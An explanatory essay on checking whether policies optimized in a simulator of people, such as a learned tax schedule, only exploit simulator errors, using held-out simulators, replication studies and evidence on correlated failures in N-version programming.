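# Testing simulation-trained policies on independently built simulators

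## Why a learned policy needs testing in a second simulator

A simulator of people is a computer program that lets a designer test a policy on artificial workers, firms, customers or drivers before anyone applies it to real people. A *policy* is a rule that maps what its operator observes to an action. Examples include a tax schedule, an interest-rate rule and the way an automated assistant replies to customers. The *agent model* is the part of the simulator that determines how the artificial people behave. A designer can write a few candidate policies by hand and compare them, or have a learning program search a vast number and keep the one with the best simulated score.

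Such a search turns up policies that work well and also policies that score well only because the artificial people are unlike real ones. To check the result, the designer runs the finished policy, unchanged, in a simulator that other people built with other assumptions or other code. There it has to beat a *baseline policy* again, usually current practice or a simple hand-written rule. Researchers on dialogue systems were running such cross-tests by the mid-2000s.

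### Optimizing a tax against simulated workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small artificial economy and let a program set its income tax. The workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. A worker's skill determines how much they earn per house. Each run covers ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the *planner*, the program acting as the government, sets the tax rate for each income bracket. The simulator divides the revenue equally among the workers.

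Both sides learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. A worker's reward rises with its money, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with its labour. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity. The method is called "two-level" reinforcement learning because the planner adjusts the tax while the workers adapt to it. An earlier paper on the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), explains that the two have to train together because a planner trained against workers with fixed habits would learn nothing about how people respond to a tax.

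Training the workers and the planner together is unstable, because each keeps changing the problem that the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore phase in labour costs and taxes gradually, and expose the workers to highly random tax rates before the planner starts to optimize. In the economy with four workers, equality times productivity was more than 12% higher under the learned tax than under rates from Emmanuel Saez's formula, a standard result in optimal tax theory.

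That 12% describes the artificial economy, and the researchers warn against applying their conclusions to the real one. Let T be the training simulator, where the search takes place, and let π be a policy. J_T(π) is the policy's score in T, and J_R(π) is the score it would get in reality. The planner maximizes J_T. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) calls this "solving" a simulator and treats it as only one step toward a policy for the real world. Anyone who has to live under the tax cares about J_R, which nobody can measure before the tax is in force.

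### Why the search favours upward errors

Let e(π) = J_T(π) − J_R(π) be the simulator's error in scoring a policy, which is positive when T makes the policy look better than it is. Then J_T(π) = J_R(π) + e(π). A search for a policy with high J_T can succeed by raising either term, and we can't separate the two using T alone.

A short inequality makes this precise. Let π_T be the policy with the highest score in T, and π_R the policy that would be best in reality. By definition J_T(π_T) is at least J_T(π_R), and rearranging gives

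e(π_T) − e(π_R) ≥ J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_T) ≥ 0.

So T overestimates the policy it selects at least as much as it overestimates the truly best one. If the selected policy scores ten points below the best one in reality, T must have overestimated it by at least ten points more than it overestimated the best one.

The policy with the highest simulated score will, on average, have a score above its true value, even if the simulator's errors are unbiased. Suppose three policies are equally good and the simulator's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three scores will exceed the true value by 0.85 on average. With a hundred such policies, the average excess is about 2.5. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as comparing billions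 of economic designs. The simulator's errors on similar tax schedules are surely correlated, so the figures for independent draws do not apply, but the highest score will still tend to be too high.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) analyzed the same effect for robots in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They randomly draw n sets of physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and average a policy's score over the n resulting simulators. This average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's score over all possible draws if the policy is fixed in advance, but it is biased upward if the policy is chosen to maximize it. The expected value of the maximized average is never below the highest score any policy could get over all possible draws, and the excess shrinks as n grows.

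### Exploitation and ordinary inaccuracy

*Simulator exploitation* means that a policy's score rises because the simulator's errors favour it, so the gain would not appear in reality. The term does not imply intent. In the notation above, the policy beats the baseline in T partly or wholly because its e(π) is larger than the baseline's.

Every simulator is inaccurate, but much of the inaccuracy is harmless. If T adds the same amount to every policy's score, the comparison with the baseline is still correct. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, show that predictive accuracy and exploitability are only loosely related. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly. Conversely, a simulator that leaves out a television showing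 static in the background predicts the scene badly, yet its value estimates are correct for every policy. They propose judging a simulator by the largest gap between real and simulated value for any policy.

The tax project's simulation had large inaccuracies that the learned policy did not visibly exploit. For the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, the researchers paid people in the United States to play a simplified form of the game, without trading, under a learned tax schedule that had not been retrained. The players earned less than the simulated workers and blocked one another's access to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers had to scale the income brackets down by a factor of three. The learned schedule still scored about the same as the Saez rates on equality times productivity, and better than no tax. It had also been competitive with the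 Saez rates in simulation. Because the people played in the economy the researchers had designed, the experiment tested little beyond the agent model.

Other results look more like exploitation. *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to a macroeconomic simulator noticeably weakened the policies that plain reinforcement learning had learned in it. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a language model playing the user first improved and then declined when a different model played the user. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) trained walking policies in newly built neural-network simulators, and the policies fell or stood still in a separate physics model.

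### People who respond to the policy

Simulators of people are prone to a kind of error that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. His paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* argued that a statistical model fitted to past data can forecast well under existing policy and still give no useful information about a new one. The relations in such a model reflect decisions people made under the old policy, so they fail when a new policy leads people to decide differently. This is the *Lucas critique*. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for business investment. The standard forecasts treated any credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to come and go will reschedule their projects to catch it. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one would have about 4.5 times the effect in the standard forecast. For a credit that returns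 often and never lasts, the ratio was about seven.

When the tax changes, the workers in Zheng and colleagues' simulator can relearn how much to build and what to sell, but they cannot emigrate or set up a company unless somebody has programmed the option. Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the workers adapt, but this holds only for the responses the simulator offers. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned economic policies, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) hold that the plausibility of the model and its fit to data limit the validity of any result.

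### An invented example: the alternating tax

The simulator T in this example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Ordinary workers earn 50 a year. High earners earn the same, plus a bonus of 100 in even-numbered years. Nobody changes how much they work, and nobody moves income from one tax year to another, because the agent model has no such action. Each year the planner sets a single flat tax rate for everyone. An ordinary worker must pay exactly 30 over two years, so the two rates must add up to 60%. The planner's score is the tax it collects from a high earner over the same two years.

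The baseline is a constant rate of 30%, which takes 60 from a high earner's 200. The planner improves on this by moving percentage points from the odd-year rate to the even-year rate. Each point moved leaves the ordinary worker's bill unchanged and takes one more unit from the bonus. The search ends at 0% in odd years and 60% in even years, with a score of 90.

A real high earner would ask to receive the bonus a few weeks later, in January of the untaxed year. Danish employees did as much for a far smaller reward. Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov (2016), in *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income*, found widespread shifting in the monthly payroll records of all Danish employees around a tax reform. Skov, Kreiner and Leth-Petersen, in a summary under the same title, give the size of the incentive: the top marginal rate fell from 63% in 2009 to 56% in 2010, and some taxpayers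 moved salary from the end of 2009 to January 2010. Once Kreiner and colleagues remove the shifting from their data, the response of taxable income to the tax rate is close to zero. A simulator without shifting would have missed most of what people did. (The workers of Zheng and colleagues do not have this blind spot. The high earners among them learned to move income between tax years, and the planner had to cope with it.)

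Suppose another team has built a simulator H in which high earners choose the year of their bonus. H is a *held-out simulator*, meaning it was not used to train or select the policy. The designer runs the constant rate and the learned schedule in H without training the planner further, and the high earners take their bonus in whichever year has the lower rate.

| Rate in odd years | Rate in even years | Tax from a high earner in T | Tax from a high earner in H |
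|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (baseline) | 30% (baseline) | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 40% | 70 | 50 |
| 10% | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 0% (learned) | 60% (learned) | 90 | 30 |

The learned schedule beats the baseline by 30 in T but loses to it by 30 in H. The table's best schedule in T is also its worst in H, because the planner used as much alternation as the rules allowed.

### Why new random seeds are not enough

An easier check is to run the policy again in T with new starting conditions or new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random draws. This detects the bias that Muratore and colleagues describe, which arises when a search fits its policy to a limited sample of simulated worlds. A fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate of how the policy does in worlds of that type.

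Fresh samples cannot reveal an error that is present in all of them. In the invented example, new seeds might vary wages and bonus sizes, and new starting conditions might change the number of high earners, but the bonuses would still arrive in even years and never move to other years. A thousand more runs would narrow the margin of error around the policy's score, but no real treasury could collect the revenue that score represents.

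Retraining from scratch with other seeds has the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues found that tax schedules learned from different seeds in the same setting were a median distance of 0.15 apart, compared with 0.57 for schedules from different settings. Such agreement is good evidence that the search is reliable, but the schedules would also agree if every run had converged on the same flaw in the simulator.

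The alternating tax fails in H only because H's builders let their workers shift income. If they had also tied the bonus to the calendar, the schedule would have scored 90 there too, giving the designer false confidence. Two teams can easily make the same simplifying assumption about behaviour even when their code differs. The value of the test therefore depends on whether the second simulator is wrong in different places from the first.

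A fall in score also needs careful interpretation, because H has errors of its own. Its high earners move their bonuses freely, whereas a real employee needs the employer's agreement. If half of real high earners managed the move, the alternating tax would collect an average of 60 from each high earner, the same as the baseline. It would collect more than the baseline if fewer managed it, and less if more did. The drop from 90 to 30 shows that the gain depends on people not moving their income, but neither simulator can establish how many would.

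## Choosing a simulator that is independent enough

If H's builders had just rewritten T in another programming language, the alternating tax would have passed. Two simulators can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to treat independence as at least six separate properties.

*Code* is the program, and *team* is the group that wrote it. *Calibration data* are the records the builders used to set the simulator's parameters. The *theory of behaviour* covers how the artificial people decide, which may be by optimizing, following handwritten rules, learning by trial and error, or acting through a language model. The *method of solving or running* includes how long a run lasts and how far the artificial people get in their learning. The *outcome definition* is the formula that turns a run into a score.

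| What differs between T and H | Exploitation that the difference can expose | Exploitation that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Gains from bugs, rounding, tie-breaking or the order in which people take turns | Gains from wrong beliefs about people in the shared specification |
| Team | Gains from one group's habits and unwritten choices | Gains from assumptions that both teams took from the same textbook or parent model |
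| Calibration data | Gains that depend on oddities of one country, period or sample | Gains from ignoring responses that neither data set records |
| Theory of behaviour | Gains that require people to be exactly as rational, or as set in their habits, as T makes them | Gains from bugs in shared code, or from actions missing in both theories |
| Method of solving or running | Gains that exist because T's runs are short, its mathematics approximate or its people half-trained | Gains from errors in the equations that both methods use |
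| Outcome definition | Gains in what T's score counts, at the expense of what it omits | Gains from wrong behaviour that feeds into both scores |

### Rebuilding a model in new code

Much of the evidence on code comes from researchers who rebuilt published *agent-based models*, which simulate many artificial individuals following simple rules to study how the group behaves. These researchers asked whether two separately programmed versions of the same model behave the same way. They did not optimize any policy, but a policy search could have exploited the discrepancies they found.

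Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, called the exercise "docking", a term borrowed from spacecraft. They applied it to Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Villages sit on a square grid, and in the main case each has five cultural attributes with fifteen possible values. The program picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. If the two agree on a randomly chosen attribute, the village copies one of the neighbour's other attributes. The run ends when every pair of neighbours agrees on everything or on nothing, and Axelrod then counted the culturally uniform regions. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had built Sugarscape, a much larger simulator whose inhabitants move, eat, trade and fight. They switched off movement, put an inhabitant in every cell, replaced the wrap-around grid with one that had edges, and installed Axelrod's copying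 rule.

Eleven of the twelve comparisons gave statistically indistinguishable results, but on the 20-by-20 grid Axelrod's program left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. The cause was a difference in turn order that the team had noticed but judged too small to fix. Sugarscape gives every village one turn before any village gets another, while Axelrod's program picks a village at random for each turn, so some act twice before others have acted at all. When the team changed Sugarscape to pick villages the same way, its average rose to 14.8 and all twelve comparisons matched.

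Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, had a similar problem when they rebuilt Axelrod and Hammond's model of ethnocentrism. The rebuilt program let agents reproduce before interacting, so new agents had no time to improve their odds of reproducing. It also went through the agents in the same order at every step, so those early in the list could fill empty space first. The share of ethnocentric agents was 68% in the rebuilt model and 76% in the original. After both details were changed to match the original, the rebuilt model's share rose to 75%.

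Published descriptions also leave gaps. In 2001 Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reported that agents can come to help one another without expecting anything back, just because they are alike. Each of their 100 agents has a numerical tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. It donates to an agent it meets if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. For *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) wrote two independent programs of this model. With three meetings per agent in each generation, the published model and both new programs had donation rates of 73 to 74%. With two meetings, the published rate was 4.3%, but both new programs gave 42.6%.

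The published text gave an offspring to the higher-scoring of two agents but did not cover ties. Edmonds and Hales's two new programs settled ties at random. When they let the agent whose turn it was win every tie, donation fell to 4.4%, almost exactly the published figure. Because the two programs agreed with each other, Edmonds and Hales could look for the fault in the original rather than in their own code. If they had compared the models only at three meetings, they would have found no discrepancy.

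A correct program can still give misleading results if nobody runs it for long enough. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt two models of social norms that Axelrod had published in 1986. Twenty agents decide whether to cheat and whether to punish the cheats they see, at some loss to themselves. In the *metanorms* version, they can also punish those who fail to punish. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm against cheating took hold every time. In the rebuilt model, the norm was also almost always in place at 100 generations. But Galan and Izquierdo ran theirs 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which was not feasible in 1986, and in the long run the norm usually collapsed. A designer who had trained a policy on 100-generation runs would have mistaken its temporary stability for lasting stability.

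All these researchers wanted two programs to match, so they removed each difference they found, but someone choosing a held-out simulator wants to keep some of the differences. If the order of turns or the treatment of ties is arbitrary, a good policy should work either way, so it helps if H handles them differently from T. Wilensky and Rand also warn that programmers who read the original source code too early start to copy its way of doing things. This matters more here, because the tester needs the simulators to stay independent.

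Rewriting a simulator is still an easy way to find bugs. In *JaxMARL-BC*, Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026) rewrote a macroeconomic simulator with learning households so that training runs 75 to 724 times faster. They checked the rewrite against the original's results and against the Krusell–Smith model, a standard model of households facing unemployment and business cycles, which the simulator should reproduce when its households are numerous and alike. They also describe EconoJax, a rewrite of the tax economy from *The AI Economist* that trains 100 workers in fifteen minutes instead of days. Running the tax schedule learned in the original economy in EconoJax would be a quick check for programming errors. But a rewrite keeps the original's list of actions, so workers in EconoJax still can't emigrate.

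### Changing the theory and keeping the code

Axtell and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which they used Axelrod's rule inside Sugarscape but let the agents move in search of food. The average number of surviving cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1. This showed that the diversity in Axelrod's model depended on agents staying in place, which an exact copy of his program would not have revealed.

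Edmonds and Hales found something similar when they changed the donation model's rules. The original model let an agent donate if the difference between the two agents' tags was less than or equal to its tolerance. When they required the difference to be strictly less than the tolerance, donation stopped entirely. Under the original rule, an agent with zero tolerance must still donate to exact copies of itself, and such copies were receiving almost all the donations. When Edmonds and Hales added slight noise to the tags at reproduction, the donation rate at three meetings fell from 73.7% to 4.0%. They concluded that the model shows cooperation among identical agents that have no choice about donating, which is a much weaker result than cooperation among similar agents.

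Some recent economic simulators make this kind of swap easy. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose between households that live forever and households that age and retire. The households can learn by reinforcement, follow rules, imitate recorded behaviour or act through a language model. If a tax works on one kind of household and fails on another, it depends on a particular theory of behaviour. But all these households run in the same program, so if it miscalculates the top tax bracket, households of every kind pay the wrong tax, and a policy can exploit the mistake whichever theory the user chose.

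*LLM Economist* (2025) departs further from standard theory by having language models play workers, each with their own occupation and preferences. Its simulated teachers are content over a wide range of working hours, while its entrepreneurs become sensitive to tax above 50 hours a week. Testing a policy on workers like these could reveal that it relies on everyone weighing income against effort by the same formula.

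A second simulator built on a different theory does not help if both simulators leave out the important action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax schedules in *The AI Economist* holds only if people cannot respond in ways the model leaves out, and that the ranking also depends on the choice of welfare function.

Changing the welfare function can make a poor result hard to interpret. In *ABIDES-Economist* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024), the simulated government gives more weight to households with debts than to households with savings. If a designer trains a schedule for equality multiplied by productivity and then scores it with these weights, a poor result could mean that the original gain was false, or only that the new score measures something else. It is safer to compute T's measure from the incomes in H first and try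 other measures afterwards. Even then, someone may compute T's measure wrongly. During Wilensky and Rand's project, a graduate student thought a variable called "cc-count" counted cooperative acts, but it counted altruistic agents.

Percentage gains can also mislead. In *LLM Economist*, the learned tax raises social welfare by 93% over the United States schedule. We can't compare that figure with the gain in *The AI Economist*, because that paper uses the Saez rates as its baseline and measures welfare on a different scale.

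The fact that a different team built a simulator is weak evidence that its model is different. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) presents a JP Morgan team's own framework, but its tax experiment uses an economy based on TaxAI, an existing simulator. A designer who trained a tax policy in TaxAI and tested it in *ADAGE* would therefore be testing it on much of the same economy. Teams that don't build on each other's simulators also make the same mistakes, often because they learned from the same literature.

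### Why varying T from inside is the weakest form

Designers often test a policy by drawing new random seeds or changing T's numerical settings. If a language model simulates the people, they may also change its *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. All of these tests keep the same code, team, theory and definition of the outcome.

Let θ be one combination of settings, and e_θ(π) the error that T makes about policy π under those settings. We can split it as

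e_θ(π) = c(π) + d_θ(π),

where c(π) is the average error over all the settings tried and d_θ(π) is the remainder, which averages to zero. Averaging a policy's score over many settings removes d and leaves c untouched. Everything the builders left out, such as the option to delay a bonus, goes into c.

Similarly, a simulated customer at a high temperature phrases a complaint in more varied ways, but its patience and knowledge of refund rules still come from the same model.

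These variations are worth trying first because they take little work, and a policy that fails them needs no further testing. Galan and Izquierdo overturned the metanorms result by dividing by ten both the cost of punishing non-punishers and the penalty non-punishers receive, which they considered more realistic. A pass shows only that the gain doesn't depend on the settings the tester chose to vary.

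### Is the candidate any good?

An independent simulator can easily be useless, so H has to pass its own tests before anyone runs the learned policy in it. A program that scores policies at random shares no errors with T, but its scores are noise. A simulator in which people ignore the policy gives every policy the same score, so no policy ever falls below the baseline. Dialogue researchers have encountered a simulated user whose results did not distinguish between strategies.

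Wilensky and Rand separate *verification*, checking that a program does what its description says, from *validation*, checking that it matches the real world. Docking is a form of verification. *The AI Economist* also reports a verification result, in which its learning method finds the optimal tax in a very simple economy where that tax is known from theory. This is good evidence that the learning works, but it provides little evidence about real taxpayers.

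Validation usually starts with fit to data, which builders define in quite different ways. Dwarakanath and colleagues take household and firm parameters from the economic literature and choose the range of actions with United States data in mind. They suggest validating such models by checking whether they reproduce well-known regularities, such as the law of demand, which says that people buy less of a good when its price rises. This test is easy to pass, because simulated shoppers who spend a fixed budget at random will also buy less, on average, of a good whose price rises. Mi and colleagues compare eight platforms and list TaxAI, ABIDES-Economist and their own as calibrated to real data, but not *The AI Economist* or EconoJax. Calibration makes a candidate more believable, but it can also make it less independent if its builders used the same records as T's builders.

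A more demanding check is to replay a past policy change that the builders did not use for calibration. A simulator can match the income distribution perfectly and still be wrong about what people do when taxes change. Lucas made this criticism of the forecasting models of his day. The Danish reform is a suitable test for a tax simulator. The tester announces the January cut in the top tax rate and checks whether some December salaries move to January.

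To check whether H can be used to distinguish good policies from bad, the tester can use it to rank several policies whose real results are known. Three policies are too few, because a random ranking would be right one time in six. With four, the chance falls to one in 24, or about 4%. The real results must also be clear enough to rank, and they often aren't, because governments tend to change several things in the same year.

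Even if a simulator ranks policies in the correct order, random variation between runs can hide the gaps between their scores. If scores vary from run to run with standard deviation s, the difference between two policies, each averaged over n independent runs, has a standard error of s√(2/n). With s = 10 and a true gap of 2 points, it takes 450 runs per policy for the gap to reach three standard errors. More runs won't help if the simulated people barely respond to the policy, because the gap itself is then close to zero.

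H can pass these checks without reproducing T's scores. Axtell and colleagues distinguish models that give identical numbers, models whose results are statistically indistinguishable, and models that only show the same relationships, such as one quantity rising with another. The last kind of match is usually enough for comparing policies. Sugarscape already showed the most surprising pattern in Axelrod's model, fewer regions on the 20-by-20 grid than on the 10-by-10, before the team fixed the order of turns. Axtell and colleagues also point out that small samples rarely reveal a difference, so anyone who wants two models to look equivalent can simply do few runs, and a designer who wants a policy to pass in H has the same temptation.

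These checks can only test a simulator on policies similar to those that governments have tried. A simulator that ranks four ordinary tax reforms correctly may still be wrong about a tax that swings between 0% and 60%, and learned policies are often unusual in this way.

### A procedure, applied to the alternating tax

1. Write down what must be true of people for the policy's gain over the baseline to be real.
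2. List the candidate simulators and drop those in which nobody can act against that condition.
3. Compare the rest with T on the six properties, and trace each one back to any parent model.
4. Set pass marks for fit and for ranking, and test the candidates with policies other than the learned one.
5. Of those that pass, choose the one that differs most from T on the property under suspicion. If there is money left, add a plain rewrite of T to catch bugs.

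For the alternating tax of the previous section, the condition is that high earners leave their income in the year it first falls due. Step 2 rules out a rewrite of T, because its high earners can't move income to another year.

The simulated economy in *The AI Economist* remains a candidate because its workers learned to shift income between tax years. But nobody has calibrated it to real data, so a tester could not tell whether the workers shift too much income or too little.

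In both *ADAGE* and *ABIDES-Economist*, households see the tax rate and choose their hours, so they can work more in the untaxed years. *ABIDES-Economist* also charges a flat rate, as the example requires, and usually advances one quarter at a time, which is short enough to separate a December payment from a January one. But in both simulators, households receive wages in the period they work, whereas Danish employees mainly changed the date of their pay. A test on either simulator might therefore reject the alternating tax for the wrong reason and get the lost revenue wrong.

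The best choice is probably *ABIDES-Economist* with an added bonus in even-numbered years and an option to take that bonus one quarter later. Without the bonus, the alternating rates raise no more revenue than the constant rate, even if nobody shifts any income. At step 4, the tester replays the Danish reform and checks that some, but not all, pay moves to January.

The people who write the delay option should not have seen the alternating tax schedule. How easily a bonus can be moved now determines whether the schedule succeeds or fails, and a designer who knows the schedule could, even without meaning to, choose a level that favors one outcome.

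## Errors that separately built simulators share

If H's builders don't see the learned schedule, they can't adjust H to favor a particular result. But they will still make other mistakes, and some of those will also be in T.

Teams that work separately can make the same errors because they use the same data. If two teams fit their tax simulators to annual tax returns, neither can tell when a salary payment has been moved from December to January. Both may mistake the fall in one year's income and the rise in the next for a change in how much people work. Teams also learn from the same textbooks. Economists learn to model people whose forecasts are right on average, an assumption called rational expectations, and all five models in one cross-test of interest-rate rules use it. Builders also tend to leave out emigration to keep their models small, since including it requires a second country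 with its own taxes. Borrowed code, such as the tax economy that *ADAGE* took from TaxAI, brings in any mistakes the original builders made.

Teams that share no data or code can still make the same errors, because some behaviour is hard for anyone to model. Nobody has data on how people would respond to a tax that no government has levied. An irritable customer is harder to simulate than a helpful one, which may be why the users in three separate dialogue simulators were all too cooperative. The classic evidence that shared difficulty can produce shared errors comes from software engineering.

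### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes ask several teams to write the same program separately, then run all the versions at once and follow the majority. They call this *N-version programming*. The method is attractive because independent failures rarely coincide. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both will fail on only one input in a million.

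Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind that arithmetic in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for an anti-missile system. The programs read simulated radar reflections, checked fifteen mostly geometrical conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

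Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million new random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already passed several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. According to Shape of Code's June 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*, independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 127 such cases. The excess is far greater for groups of three or more, which failed together on 704 cases when the same rates imply less than one. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

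Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The students gave very similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the job had been hardest. The most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

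Knight and Leveson's experiment could not have detected a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program. They thought such a fault very unlikely, and its existence would only have strengthened their conclusion. Undetected shared faults are a much bigger worry for simulators of people, because there is no reference program for how taxpayers behave.

### The dispute over the experiment

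Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students, blamed the result on how Knight and Leveson had run the project. They objected that the programmers were students doing coursework, the specification was only six pages long, and the programs had received little testing. In UCLA's own experiment, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language, and the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

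Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that UCLA had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided, although faults that look unrelated can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated the algorithms, which left the teams few design choices. A NASA study of twenty programs, whose analysts included one of the critics, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

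The anti-missile task itself may have inflated the number of coincident failures. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) noted that the anti-missile program combines many of its conditions with a logical OR. If one condition is true, a mistake about another doesn't change the output. Mistakes therefore show only when the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs in every program. Bishop calculated that this masking could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred even if the underlying mistakes were independent, so the task may be close to a worst case. But masking can't fully explain coincident failures. The NASA programs, which calculated an aircraft's acceleration, had little room for it, and a majority vote of three programs was still only about four times as reliable as a single program.

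Some errors in simulators of people stay hidden under ordinary policies. A wrong rule about tax avoidance makes no difference until a policy makes avoidance worthwhile. Two simulators that share this error could agree with each other and with the historical record on every ordinary tax, then both mispredict the effects of the first unusual one.

*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) provides the most favourable evidence for separate development. In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same acceleration problem that NASA had set in 1985. Only four of the 34 programs failed in 100,000 tests, and there were 57 joint failures. Given the four programs' failure counts, about 63 joint failures would be expected if they failed independently, so they failed together no more often than chance would predict.

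The 34 Hong Kong programs had many faults in common before they passed about 1,200 acceptance tests each. One display error appeared in 13 of them. Some of the mistakes were also ones that American students had made in a NASA experiment seventeen years earlier, using a different programming language. For example, eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits.

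Thorough testing against known answers can remove shared errors, but it doesn't always. Bishop describes an experiment with a reactor shutdown program in which the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults overall, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Omissions and ambiguities in a specification can mislead the tester as easily as the programmer. Simulators of people are probably closer to this case, since a builder can check them against only a few past reforms.

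A second version can still be useful even if it shares some errors with the first. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some single programs were more reliable than some of the trios.

### Why uneven difficulty is enough

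Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs written in complete isolation can still fail together. They treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to a specification. Some inputs cause more of these programs to fail than others do.

The argument carries over to simulators. Pick a behaviour at random, such as how people time their bonuses or how customers react to a refusal. Let θ be the probability that a modelling team gets this behaviour wrong in a particular direction. If two teams work independently, both make the error with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all behaviours, the probability that they share an error is E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

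E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two teams' average error rates, which is what we would get by assuming independence. The excess, Var(θ), can't be negative, and it is zero only if every behaviour is equally easy to get wrong.

Suppose one behaviour in ten is hard, with θ = 0.8, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.02. These numbers are invented.

- The average error rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098.
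- Independence predicts a shared error on 0.098² = 0.0096 of behaviours.
- The true figure is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.064, nearly seven times as many.

If T has a certain flaw, the probability that H has it too is 0.064 / 0.098, or 0.66 when calculated from the unrounded values. If we knew nothing about T, the probability would be 0.098.

The probability jumps because T's flaw suggests that the behaviour is hard. About 82% of a team's errors are on hard behaviours (0.08 out of 0.098), and the other team gets those behaviours wrong 80% of the time. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too.

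The relevant figure for a policy test is 0.66, the chance that H has a flaw given that T has it, because a policy that exploits T depends on a flaw already present in T. The higher this chance, the weaker the evidence from a pass on H. The 0.66 figure already assumes that the teams worked in complete isolation, so stricter secrecy between them would not lower it.

Nobody knows the value of θ for a real behaviour. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating it for a single input would take many independently written programs. Only a few teams have built tax simulators. The model also describes averages over many possible teams, so any particular pair may do much better or worse.

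### Making the second team work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both teams find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If T's team uses method A and H's team uses method B, the probability of a shared error becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

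The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same behaviours, and negative if one tends to fail where the other succeeds. So two simulators can, in principle, share fewer errors than independence predicts.

The invented example shows how much the overlap between the two methods' hard behaviours matters. In every row of this table, one behaviour in ten is hard for each method, and the θ values are the same as before. Only the overlap changes from row to row.

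| Hard behaviours for A and B | Probability that both simulators have an error | Probability that H has T's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones | 0.064 | 0.66 |
| Half in common | 0.034 | 0.35 |
| Overlap only by chance (zero covariance) | 0.0096 | 0.098 |
| None in common | 0.0035 | 0.036 |

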